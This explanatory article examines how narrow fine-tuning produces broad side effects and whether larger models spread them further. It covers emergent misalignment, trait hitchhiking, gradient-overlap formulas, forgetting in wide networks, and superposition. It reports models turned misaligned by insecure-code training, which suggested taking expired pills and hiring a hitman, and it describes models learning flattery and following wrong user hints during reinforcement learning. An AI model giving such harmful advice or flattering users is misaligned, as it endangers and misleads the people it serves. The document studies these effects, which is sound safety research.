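# How Model Size Affects the Breadth of Side Effects from Narrow Training

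## What narrow training and its side effects are

Training a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In the best-known case, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment or explanation. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as intended, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested that a bored user search the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make them woozy, and it proposed a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% before the training.

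The further training in this story is *narrow training*, which means training an existing model on one task or one kind of data. The medicine-cabinet answer is a *side effect*, a change in behaviour on inputs that the narrow training did not contain and was not meant to affect. Side effects can also be good. For example, a model trained on algebra might get better at logic puzzles. Betley and colleagues called the kind of side effect seen in the medicine-cabinet answer *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after training on narrow flawed data.

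Control experiments by Betley and colleagues show that further training alone does not produce broad misbehaviour. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not develop it. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training data had asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. A third group, trained to stop refusing harmful requests, complied with such requests but did not show the same broad misbehaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the training examples matters, as well as their content. This is a hypothesis, but the different results from identical code are decent evidence for it.

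### How the training works

The GPT-4o experiment used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the training data pair prompts with finished answers. The model assigns a probability to each token of the answer (a word or a piece of one) given the text before it, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the network, to raise that probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the objective is the same as in the model's original training on bulk text. The data differ, and the optimiser skips the prompt tokens so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

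In *reinforcement learning*, the model samples its own answers, and a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a *reward*, which is a single number. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a maths problem and two are correct. If correct solutions get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average reward is 0.25. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus this average, so a correct solution has an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one has −0.25. (Working algorithms rescale these numbers in various ways.) The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. This is *on-policy training* because the current model produced the answers, unlike supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of other people's answers.

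As Lambert notes, several common algorithms give every token in an answer the same advantage because they don't separately estimate which tokens contributed to the result. This can cause side effects. If a correct solution opens with a compliment to the user, the update reinforces the compliment along with the algebra. Wrong solutions have negative advantages, so the effect would cancel out if they contained compliments just as often, but if correct solutions are even slightly more flattering, the model learns to flatter more.

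Many experiments on side effects save computing power by using *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 32 trains a 4,096-by-32 matrix and a 32-by-4,096 matrix, whose product is added to the original weights. Together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Training so few numbers doesn't confine the effects to the training task, because the added matrices act on every input, including those unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues cite follow-up work in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce emergent misalignment.

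To say how far training has moved a model, researchers often use the *KL divergence* between its output probabilities and those of the original model. If the trained model assigns probability $P(x)$ to output $x$ and the original assigned $Q(x)$, then

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

A model that used to answer "yes" half the time and now does so 90% of the time has moved by about 0.37 on this measure (using natural logarithms). The result would be the same if "no" had risen to 90%, so the measure shows the size of a change but not whether it is harmful. The result also depends on the prompts used to compute it, so a figure from coding prompts doesn't measure changes in the model's marriage advice.

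### Lost ability and spread disposition

Narrow training can damage or alter the rest of a model in several ways, and discussions of "side effects" tend to mix them up.

*Forgetting* is the loss, after new training, of something the model could do before. If GPT-4o had been unable to translate French after its insecure-code training, that would have been forgetting. *Interference* is harm to one task from an update that helps another. For example, when a model trains on French and code together, an update that improves its code can make its French slightly worse until the next batch of French repairs the damage. If the training data contains no more French, the damage can accumulate and become forgetting.

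The insecure-code result fits neither description very well. Four in five of the model's answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, so it could evidently still respond decently. The training changed the model's disposition, meaning which answers it tends to give out of the many it could. The model learned this disposition from code, but also showed it when giving advice about boredom and marriage.

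Researchers measure forgetting by scoring a model on questions with right answers before and after the narrow training. To measure whether a disposition has spread, they ask open questions that don't steer the model toward any particular answer, and examine its responses. As models grow, forgetting can decrease while the disposition spreads further. In a hypothetical example, a small and a large model have both learned to write insecure code. The small model falls from 60% to 50% on a school maths test and gives harmful advice in 1% of its answers to open questions. The large model falls from 90% to 89% on the maths test and gives harmful advice in 15%. These results are compatible, and retained ability may even be a precondition for the spread, since a model needs some knowledge of medicines to give plausible bad advice about them.

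Forgetting can also hide a disposition that has spread beyond the training task. Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate each answer for harm and a similar judge to filter out incoherent answers. A model too damaged to write coherently has few answers left to count, however harmful its tendencies. This is a reason to distrust any single "degradation" score that averages forgetting with the spread of a disposition.

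Some tests don't clearly separate lost knowledge from changed behavior. For example, TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tempt models to repeat popular falsehoods. A lower score might mean that the model no longer knows the truth, or that it has become more likely to say false things. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) ran TruthfulQA alongside a misalignment test on a dozen open models trained on insecure code. A training run damaged at least one of the two scores in 15 cases, and it damaged both in only 5 of them. A drop in TruthfulQA after narrow training is therefore not simply the same thing as emergent misalignment.

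### Breadth and magnitude

*Breadth* is how many unrelated behaviours change, and how far they are from the training data. *Magnitude* is how large each change is. Suppose that before training, models A and B each misbehave 2% of the time in eight unrelated areas, such as medical advice, tax questions and relationships. After training, A misbehaves 42% of the time on medical advice and still 2% everywhere else, while B misbehaves 7% of the time in all eight areas. The average increase is 5 percentage points for both, so a benchmark that reports only the average would give them the same score, even though A's side effect is large and narrow and B's is small and broad. Breadth and magnitude therefore need to be measured separately.

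Testing each area separately can also miss small increases. With 100 answers per area before and after training, A's jump is unmistakable, but a rise from 2% to 7% in one of B's areas is only about 1.7 standard errors and would usually count as noise. An experimenter would report one changed behaviour for A and perhaps none for B. Pooling B's eight areas makes the increase clear (nearly five standard errors) but hides which areas it came from. Studies with few questions are therefore biased towards finding large, concentrated side effects.

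The choice of questions can change the measured rate more than threefold, even for the same model with the same training. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original researchers picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein instead wrote 240 neutral sentence openings, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception, power seeking and self-preservation. They also subtracted the score of a matching model trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's good behaviour. One opening concerns what the speaker would do after a betrayal of trust. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, wrote about ending a friendship after secure-code training, but about a gun and someone begging for their life after insecure-code training.

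Emergent misalignment is uneven even where it is broad. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, misaligned behaviour rose by 23.1 percentage points on a deception test, 19.5 on TruthfulQA and 13.4 on their own benchmark. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across evaluation questions.

Part of the pattern comes from how close a prompt is to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far the original model's internal representation of each evaluation prompt was from the centre of the training data. The trained model's answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer, with a rank correlation between distance and harmfulness that averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues argue that this counts against explanations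 in which the model takes on an evil persona. Betley and colleagues found that formatting alone had a similar effect. Misaligned answers became more frequent when they asked for replies in the form of Python code, including in models that had shown no emergent misalignment on the plain questions.

The breadth of a side effect depends on how varied the changed behaviours are, as well as how many there are. Eight changes that all concern programming are a narrower side effect than eight that range from tax law to bereavement. A good measurement would report how quickly the effect fades with distance from the training task, but most studies to date give a single overall rate.

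### Hitchhiking and why model size matters

Reinforcement learning can produce its own side effect, *hitchhiking*, in which rewarding one behaviour also strengthens an unrewarded one because the two share parameters. For example, a training run might reward a model only for code that passes its tests. Persisting after a failed test helps the model earn that reward. If the same parameters also govern persistence after a user has said no, that tendency grows too, even though no user refused anything during training.

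Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the word more widely. For them a trait hitchhikes whenever the reward does not explicitly target it and training nonetheless amplifies or suppresses it by shifting probability between outputs. Shared parameters are one possible cause; simple co-occurrence, as with the compliments above, is another. They compare it to the silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, and which within a few generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Their bookkeeping comes from evolutionary biology, where it goes by the name of the Price equation. Give every output a score $s$ for the trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one update multiplies that output's probability. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

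$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

If half of a model's outputs are flattering, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the rest by 0.9, flattery rises from 50% to 55%, and the covariance is indeed 0.05. (For traits that someone reads off the model's internals, a further term appears, since the same output can score differently after an update.)

To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. In runs where the suggestion was right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. With suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with none, the effect stayed near zero. The covariances closely matched the measured changes.

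It clearly demonstrates hitchhiking in the wide sense but is weaker evidence for the narrow sense. The questions had four options, so a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, but one that is right half the time is. Following hints was therefore a way to earn the reward and did not need to depend on changes to another behaviour's parameters. The equation is also, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, an accounting identity that explains a change after the update but does not predict one. It therefore does not show what $\omega$ would be in a larger model.

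That gap matters because their models had 0.5 billion and 2 billion parameters. *Model size* means the number of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so it must be clear whether its stated size is the total or the active part. Schreiber and Goldstein use totals, which puts DeepSeek-V3.1 at 671 billion. *Scale* is a looser term that also covers training data and compute. For closed models, outsiders often have only estimates of size, such as the 200 billion parameters that Schreiber and Goldstein assume for GPT-4o, and a comparison between GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model is at best a comparison of scale.

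Most controlled experiments on side effects use models far smaller than those at the frontier. For instance, many follow-ups to the insecure-code result used chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Such experiments overestimate the danger of hitchhiking in large reinforcement learning runs if side effects narrow as models grow, and underestimate it if side effects widen. Some evidence suggests that emergent misalignment, at least, depends on model size.

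A fair comparison of model sizes requires *equal task gain*, which means comparing models when they have learned the narrow task equally well. A large model may learn the task faster than a small one, so after the same number of training steps it would have learned more of it, and more learning could cause more side effects at any size.

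## How training on one task changes behaviour on another

All of a model's behaviours depend on the same parameters, so an update that improves its algebra also changes, usually by a tiny amount, how likely it is to flatter a user about their poetry. A short formula gives the size of that change when the update is small.

### The effect of one update

Suppose a model receives a prompt $x$ and produces an output $y$. Let $\theta$ be the list of the model's parameters and $\pi(y|x)$ the probability that the model gives to $y$. The *gradient* $\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$ is a list as long as $\theta$, in which each entry is the rate at which the logarithm of that probability rises as one parameter increases. The simplest reinforcement learning update, a *policy-gradient step*, moves the parameters along this gradient:

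$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step, and $A$ is the advantage of $y$ (its reward minus the average).

Now take a prompt $x'$ and an output $y'$ that played no part in the update, such as a user's poem and a reply full of praise. When the parameters change slightly, a smooth function of them changes by approximately its own gradient times the change, added up over all parameters. For the log-probability of the praise this gives

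$$\Delta\log\pi(y'|x')\approx\eta\,A\,\langle\nabla\log\pi(y'|x'),\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This is the *gradient overlap* of the two behaviours. Rewarding one behaviour strengthens the other if the overlap is positive, leaves it unchanged if the overlap is zero, and weakens it if the overlap is negative.

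For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (3, 4) for the algebra answer and (5, 0) for the praise. Let $\eta$ be 0.01 and $A$ be 0.75. The algebra answer's overlap with itself is 25, so its log-probability rises by 0.1875, which makes it about 21% more likely. Its overlap with the praise is 15, so the log-probability of the praise rises by 0.1125, which makes the praise about 12% more likely. The log-probability of the praise rises 60% as much as that of the algebra answer, even though the praise was not rewarded.

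Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used this kind of step-by-step analysis to study how fine-tuning on one example changes a language model's predictions on others. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derived the corresponding formula for reinforcement learning. In both analyses, the overlap includes the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, which uses the model's gradients to measure how similar two inputs are. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier of handwritten digits. After one deliberately large training step on an image of a 4, the classifier assigned the label "4" a higher probability for an image of a 9, which looks similar. Its predictions for images of a 0 hardly changed.

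*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that the one-step formula is symmetric, because the inner product is the same in either order. If a step on algebra makes praise more likely, an equal step on praise makes the algebra answer more likely by the same amount. An experimenter who suspects such a link can therefore test it in whichever direction is easier.

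The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the overlap of two 500-token answers is a sum over 250,000 pairs of tokens. Even a weak similarity can add up if it has the same sign in most pairs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, simplifies the calculation by using only the first token of each reply, because in earlier work the first token largely determined whether a model refused.

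### Behaviour that earns no reward

Suppose that each answer consists of a solution $s$ and an opening $c$, which is either a compliment or not, and that the model chooses the two independently. The log-probability of the answer is then the sum of two parts, and so is the average update over many sampled answers:

$$E[A\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)]=E[A\,\nabla\log\pi(s|x)]+E[A\,\nabla\log\pi(c|x)].$$

If the reward depends only on the solution, then $A$ is unrelated to $c$, and the last term equals $E[A]$ times $E[\nabla\log\pi(c|x)]$. The first factor is zero because advantages are constructed to average to zero, and the second is zero because the probabilities of all possible openings must sum to one. On average, training therefore does not directly make the compliment more or less likely.

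It moves all the same. The remaining term, the push on the solutions, changes the log-probability of the opening by

$$\eta\,\langle\nabla\log\pi(c|x),\;E[A\,\nabla\log\pi(s|x)]\rangle,$$

and this is zero only if the compliment's gradient is at right angles to the average push on the solutions. The same expression, with a different prompt in the first slot, covers praise for poems and anything else the model might do. This is hitchhiking in the narrow sense, through shared parameters. The covariance that Soubki and colleagues compute does include it, since their $\omega$ is the factor by which an output's probability actually changes. Anyone who calculated the covariance from the rewards alone would get zero and miss the effect.

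This holds only on average, because a real batch is small. In the earlier example, two of eight solutions were correct, and the advantages were +0.75 for each correct solution and −0.25 for each wrong one. If four of the eight open with a compliment, the advantages of those four sum to zero when one of them is correct, +1 when two are, and −1 when none are. These chance effects mostly cancel over many batches, but not perfectly, so the frequency of compliments also drifts a little at random.

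Negative advantages also have a side effect. When an update lowers the score of one option in a list, the other options share the freed probability. The update also raises each of their scores in proportion to how likely that option already was, so the most likely of them gains most. Ren and Sutherland call a related phenomenon the "squeezing effect" and use it to explain a known problem with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When a model trains for too long on answers it didn't generate, even the preferred answers can become less likely.

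### Side effect per unit of task gain

A comparison between a small and a large model should not depend on the learning rate that each developer happened to use. Write $g$ for the gradient of the trained output and $g'$ for that of the other one. Dividing the change in the other output by the change in the trained output gives

$$R=\frac{\langle g',g\rangle}{\langle g,g\rangle}=\cos(g',g)\,\frac{\|g'\|}{\|g\|},$$

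where $\|g\|$ is the length of $g$ and the cosine measures how closely the two directions agree. The learning rate and the advantage cancel out. $R$ is the side effect per unit of task gain, 0.6 in the two-parameter example. When the two gradients are equally long, it is just the cosine.

This is the measure to use when comparing models of different sizes because, unlike the raw overlap, it does not give a model a worse score just for learning faster. The raw overlap grows when gradients get longer.

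$R$ can also mislead because a rise of about 0.1 in log-probability can mean going from 1% to 1.1% or from 50% to 55%, and a user would notice only the second. For a whole task, it is better to let $g$ be the gradient of the average reward and $g'$ the gradient of the rate at which the other behaviour occurs. $R$ is then the change in that rate per point of reward, which holds task gain equal when models are compared.

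Comparisons involving very capable models can also mislead, because the gradient of an answer shrinks as the model masters it. With two options, the gap between prediction and target is fifty times smaller when the correct answer has a probability of 99% than when it has 50%. If nothing else differs, the gradient is fifty times shorter and $R$ is fifty times larger. A large model that starts out nearly perfect could therefore appear to have severe side effects per unit of gain only because it has almost nothing left to gain. Comparisons should use tasks on which both models start with similar success.

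### Random directions and effective dimension

One reason to expect $R$ to shrink with model size is geometrical. Two random directions in a plane often have a cosine of 0.7 or more, but in a space with many dimensions they are nearly at right angles. The cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions is a sum of $d$ products, each about $1/d$ in size and with a random sign. The signs mostly cancel, so the sum is only about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as one product, or about $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.1 for a hundred dimensions, 0.001 for a million and about 0.00003 for a billion. If the gradients of unrelated behaviours were random directions in parameter space, training a large model on one behaviour would have almost no side effects on the others.

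But gradients don't spread evenly over that space. Some directions carry much more of their length than others, and two gradients that both lean on the popular directions overlap more than the parameter count suggests. Let $\lambda_i$ be the average squared length of the model's gradients along direction $i$ (using the principal axes of their distribution). For independent gradients with no common average, the typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

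$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

is the *effective dimension*. It equals the parameter count only if all the $\lambda_i$ are equal. Suppose instead that in a model with a billion parameters, 1,000 directions carry half of the squared length and the rest is evenly spread. The effective dimension is then about 4,000 and the typical cosine about 0.016, which is five hundred times larger than the naive figure.

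For a single token and a single weight matrix, the gradient combines two much shorter lists of numbers: the activations that enter the matrix and the error signal that comes back from the output. The overlap (cosine similarity) of two such gradients is the overlap of their activations times the overlap of their error signals. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory of forgetting on this factorisation. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, if the activations and error signals were random, each of the two overlaps would be about 1/64. Their product would be about 1/4,096, the same as for random directions in 16.8 million dimensions.

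The activations are not random, though. Tomihari compared the activations just before the output layer for distinct samples and found an average cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, two small open language models. If 0.6 replaces one of the factors of 1/64, the cosine of the gradients rises to about 0.009, about the size expected for random directions in 11,000 dimensions. This is only an illustration of how gradients for a matrix with millions of entries could overlap as much as random directions in a far smaller space, since Tomihari's figures concern one layer and the error signals might cancel some of the similarity.

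Tomihari also proves that in reinforcement learning, if no two activation vectors have a negative inner product, the component of the update that depends only on the activations pushes up the sampled token more than any other token in every context. For example, if a rewarded algebra solution begins with "Certainly", this component also favours "Certainly" in answers about poems and tax returns. The other component depends on how the activations respond to the parameters and can distinguish contexts, so the total update does not necessarily favour the token everywhere.

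### Random and persistent overlap

Side effects also depend on whether the overlap stays the same from one step to the next. Suppose a model has an effective dimension of one million, so a typical accidental cosine is 0.001, and it trains for 10,000 steps. Assume also that all gradients have the same length, and that one unit is the effect of one step on the trained behaviour.

If the overlap is random and independent at each step, some steps strengthen the other behaviour and others weaken it. The sum of 10,000 such changes is typically about 100 times the size of one, so the side effect is about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 units. If the overlap is +0.001 at every step, no changes cancel, and the total is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 units.

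Raising the effective dimension a hundredfold, to 100 million, reduces the typical accidental cosine to 0.0001. Both kinds of accidental overlap then cause a tenth as much damage. There is no reason to expect the same reduction when the overlap exists because the two behaviours use the same internal feature, so it stays at 0.001 in the table.

| Overlap | Total after 10,000 steps, effective dimension 1 million | Effective dimension 100 million |
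|---|---|---|
| Accidental, redrawn at every step | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Accidental, same at every step | 10 | 1 |
| From a shared feature, cosine 0.001 in both models | 10 | 10 |

Persistent overlap between two tasks' gradients doesn't prove that the behaviours have anything in common. The gradients can point in slightly similar directions by accident, and if they keep doing so, the side effect grows linearly with the number of training steps. Larger models have less of this accidental overlap. Whether they also have fewer side effects from shared features depends on whether they separate tasks or share more between them, which we can't determine from geometry alone.

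These totals are small compared with the 10,000 units that the trained behaviour receives. If one unit is a rise of 0.001 in log-probability, 10 units make the other behaviour only 1% more likely. A side effect would be noticeable after 10,000 such steps only if the overlap were persistent and much larger than 0.001. A persistent overlap of 0.1 would make the other behaviour about 2.7 times as likely.

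Narrow training tends to produce overlaps between tasks that persist from step to step. The gradient at each step is the average gradient for the task plus a remainder specific to the batch. The remainders vary roughly at random, so their side effects tend to cancel, but the average points in much the same direction until the model has changed substantially. Its side effects can therefore accumulate over ten thousand steps on insecure code. More of the side effects should cancel over the same number of steps on a varied mixture, because those steps share a weaker common direction.

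The evidence on how long overlaps persist is mixed. In the digit experiments of *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the strength of influence between digits changed a lot during training, but which digits influenced each other most stayed fairly stable. The link between 4 and 9 built up over many steps, then faded as the classifier neared its final state. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a less stable case, in which a network learns a hierarchy of living things. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, examples of dogs helped it with sparrows. The harmful influence between mammals and birds peaked later, when the network was learning to tell them apart.

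Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that accumulated influence explains some hallucinations in language models. After fine-tuning, a model might answer question A with phrases or facts it learned from the answer to question B. This hypothesis fits the formula well, since the questions in a fine-tuning set tend to share a format and tone, which would give them a persistent overlap.

### Width and forgetting in image classifiers

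*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) is the best-known early test of whether size reduces interference. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues trained image classifiers on one task after another and varied the *width*, the number of units in each layer. In the first benchmark, each task was to classify handwritten digits rotated to one of five angles, from 0 to 90 degrees. The second split the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a photo collection, into 20 tasks of five categories each. Each network trained on each task for five passes over its data. The researchers measured *average forgetting*, the average drop, in percentage points, from a task's best accuracy to its accuracy at the end.

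| Network | Average forgetting | Accuracy just after learning a task |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, width 32 | 36.9 | 95.5% |
| Rotated digits, width 2,048 | 26.7 | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100, standard width | 37.3 | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100, eight times the width | 29.4 | 87.5% |

The wider networks forgot less even though they learned each task at least as well, so the difference was not due to weaker learning. Parameter count does not explain it either. On CIFAR-100, a network with 10 layers and 3.72 million parameters had an average forgetting of 29.4 points, while a narrower network with 28 layers and 3.58 million parameters had 36.2. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that gradients grow larger in the early layers of deep networks and so move the weights further.

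They propose three overlapping explanations for the benefit of width. First, they show that the increase in the old task's loss after one step on the new task is an inner product of gradients, as in the formula above, and they found that the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular in wider networks. Second, the gradients of wider networks were sparser, with more entries close to zero, so a new task altered fewer weights. Third, wider networks moved a shorter distance from the solution of the first task. In the *lazy regime*, an idealisation for very wide networks, the weights barely move during training and the network behaves almost like a linear function of them. Forgetting cannot exceed the distance moved times the steepest slope of the old task's loss nearby, so it stays small when the weights barely move.

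The results don't fit a simple $1/\sqrt{d}$ law. The layer sizes imply that the digit network grew from about 27,000 to 5.8 million parameters, a factor of roughly 220. If forgetting had fallen in proportion to the typical cosine between random directions, it would have dropped about fifteenfold, but it dropped by little more than a quarter. The comparison is crude because accuracy is not proportional to gradient overlap, but it suggests that most of the interference came from overlaps that extra width did not reduce. This is unsurprising, since the tasks use the same ten digits at different angles.

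Later work found that increasing width has diminishing returns. Guha and Lakshman (2024) tested widths up to 65,536 in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*. They assume that the relative distance the weights move falls as width to the power $-\beta$. From this they derive an upper bound on forgetting that falls at the same rate and rises linearly with the number of later tasks. The best-fitting $\beta$ was 0.311 for rotated digits and 0.12 for rotated pictures of clothing, so halving the distance requires a network about nine times as wide for the digits and about 320 times as wide for the clothing.

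*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) raised a more serious objection. Wider versions of a practical image network forgot less only if training stopped early. Training to high accuracy on each task removed the benefit, and the weights moved a long way even in networks wider than those in common use. Wenger and colleagues attribute the apparent benefit mainly to the wide networks having learned less, which left them less to forget. This explanation does not fit the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose wide networks learned more. But the finding about longer training still stands, and it limits the earlier result, that wider networks forget less, to brief training.

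Graldi and colleagues seem to offer the best reconciliation. Whether a wide network is lazy depends on its *parameterisation*, the rule for how its initial weights, outputs and learning rate scale with width. They compared the usual rule, under which wider networks become lazier, with μP, under which the internal features keep changing at any width. Forgetting fell with width under the usual rule but not under μP. They also repeated the longer training of Wenger and colleagues and found that it pushed networks out of the lazy regime. Across widths and settings, networks whose features changed more also forgot more. A theoretical analysis, *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025), likewise finds that width helps in the lazy setting with early stopping.

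Greater size therefore reduces interference in these networks only when it also makes them change less. But very lazy networks learned new tasks poorly, and the best compromise in two of the benchmarks was about a tenth of the way from fully lazy to the standard amount of feature learning. Graldi and colleagues also found an exception that may be their most relevant result for language models. When each task contained many categories, the first task worked like pretraining. Later tasks could reuse its features and barely altered them, and wider networks forgot less. Large language models start from much broader pretraining, so their forgetting could depend on size in a way that small networks trained from scratch would not reveal.

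### Where the approximation fails

The overlap formula is accurate only for small steps. For a model that chooses between two equally likely answers and is controlled by a single parameter, the formula gives a rise of 0.25 in the log-probability of the trained answer after a step with $\eta A=1$, and the true rise is 0.22. For a step ten times as large, the formula gives 2.5, but the true rise is 0.69, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Tomihari considers the error negligible in practice, since reinforcement learning on language models uses small learning rates and usually caps the length of the gradient. This is reasonable for one step, but the gradients change over a long run, so multiplying the initial overlap by 10,000, as in the example above, is an extrapolation.

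The choice of optimiser can change the sign of a side effect. The formula assumes that the update follows the gradient, but most language model training uses Adam or a relative of it, which divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradient. Suppose the trained behaviour has the gradient (10, 1) and the other behaviour (1, −5). The plain overlap is 10 − 5 = +5, so an ordinary gradient step strengthens both. Adam's first step moves both parameters by the same amount, so the other behaviour changes in proportion to 1 − 5 = −4 and gets weaker. If $P$ stands for this rescaling, the side effect per unit of task gain becomes $\langle g',Pg\rangle/\langle g,Pg\rangle$. Adam also blends in gradients from earlier steps, so each update depends partly on earlier batches. The overlap of raw gradients therefore doesn't reliably predict side effects in a run that uses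 Adam, even for a single step.

Changes in the model's internal features are the hardest problem, because they alter the overlap during training. Two behaviours whose gradients start at right angles can come to share a feature, which could not be predicted from those initial gradients. Extreme width does not guarantee stability either. Wenger and colleagues found that a mathematical condition for the gradients to stay nearly constant failed even in a simple network ten million units wide. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* uses a weaker assumption, that the ranking of influences stays roughly the same while their sizes change. That is enough to predict which behaviours a narrow task will affect most, but not how much they will have changed by the end of training.

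## Whether larger models separate tasks or share more between them

A larger model has more capacity to represent unrelated tasks, such as algebra and poetry, separately, which could reduce the overlap between their gradients. It may also represent a proof in French and the same proof in English in a shared way, in which case training on one changes how the model handles the other. Researchers have found signs of both, mostly through indirect measurements, because very few studies compare gradient overlap across model sizes.

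### What extra width does to interference

Neural networks seem to represent many properties of their input, such as "this text is in French" or "the speaker is joking", as directions in the space of their activations. These properties are called *features*. A layer with 1,000 activations has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, and text has far more properties worth representing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*.

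Their toy model squeezes a list $x$ of feature values into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$. If only feature $i$ is active, with strength 1, the output for feature $j$ receives $W_j\cdot W_i$. Any two features whose directions are not at right angles therefore interfere with each other.

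The best way to store five features in two dimensions depends on how often the features occur. When all five were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other, and ReLU removes some of the remaining errors.

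Superposition matters for side effects because activation overlap is one of the two factors in the gradient overlap for a weight matrix. If the directions for "French" and "joking" overlap, an update on French text also slightly changes how the model handles jokes.

Extra width reduces the overlap between any two features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a similar toy model and found that when a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, the squared overlap between two features is inversely proportional to the width. They argue that this explains why larger language models predict text better, and report that four families of open models match the prediction. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the derivation assumes feature directions spread evenly through the space, an assumption with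 numerical support in the toy model.

But a wider network may use its extra room to store more features. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, doubling the width doubled the number of features learned, as long as there were plenty left to learn. If $F$ features have equal length and their directions spread evenly through $m$ dimensions, the interference on one feature, measured as the sum of its squared overlaps with all the others, is $F/m-1$.

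| Width | Features stored | Total squared overlap of one feature with the others | Average per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 7 | 0.00088 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 3 | 0.00038 |
| 2,000 | 16,000 | 7 | 0.00044 |

If the number of features stays the same, doubling the width more than halves the interference. If the number of features also doubles, each pair interferes half as much, but each feature overlaps with twice as many others, so the total doesn't change. Superposition therefore predicts that accidental side effects on any one behaviour weaken as models widen, but not that their sum across all behaviours shrinks. The gain per parameter is also modest, because at a fixed depth the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width. Reducing a pair's squared overlap to a quarter takes about 16 times as many parameters.

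### Unrelated tasks in larger models

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that unrelated tasks separate. The researchers trained language models of the open OLMo design, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering of 100 tokens. For the gradient measurements, the researchers included 100 examples of this task every 100 batches and compared its gradient with the gradient from the ordinary text.

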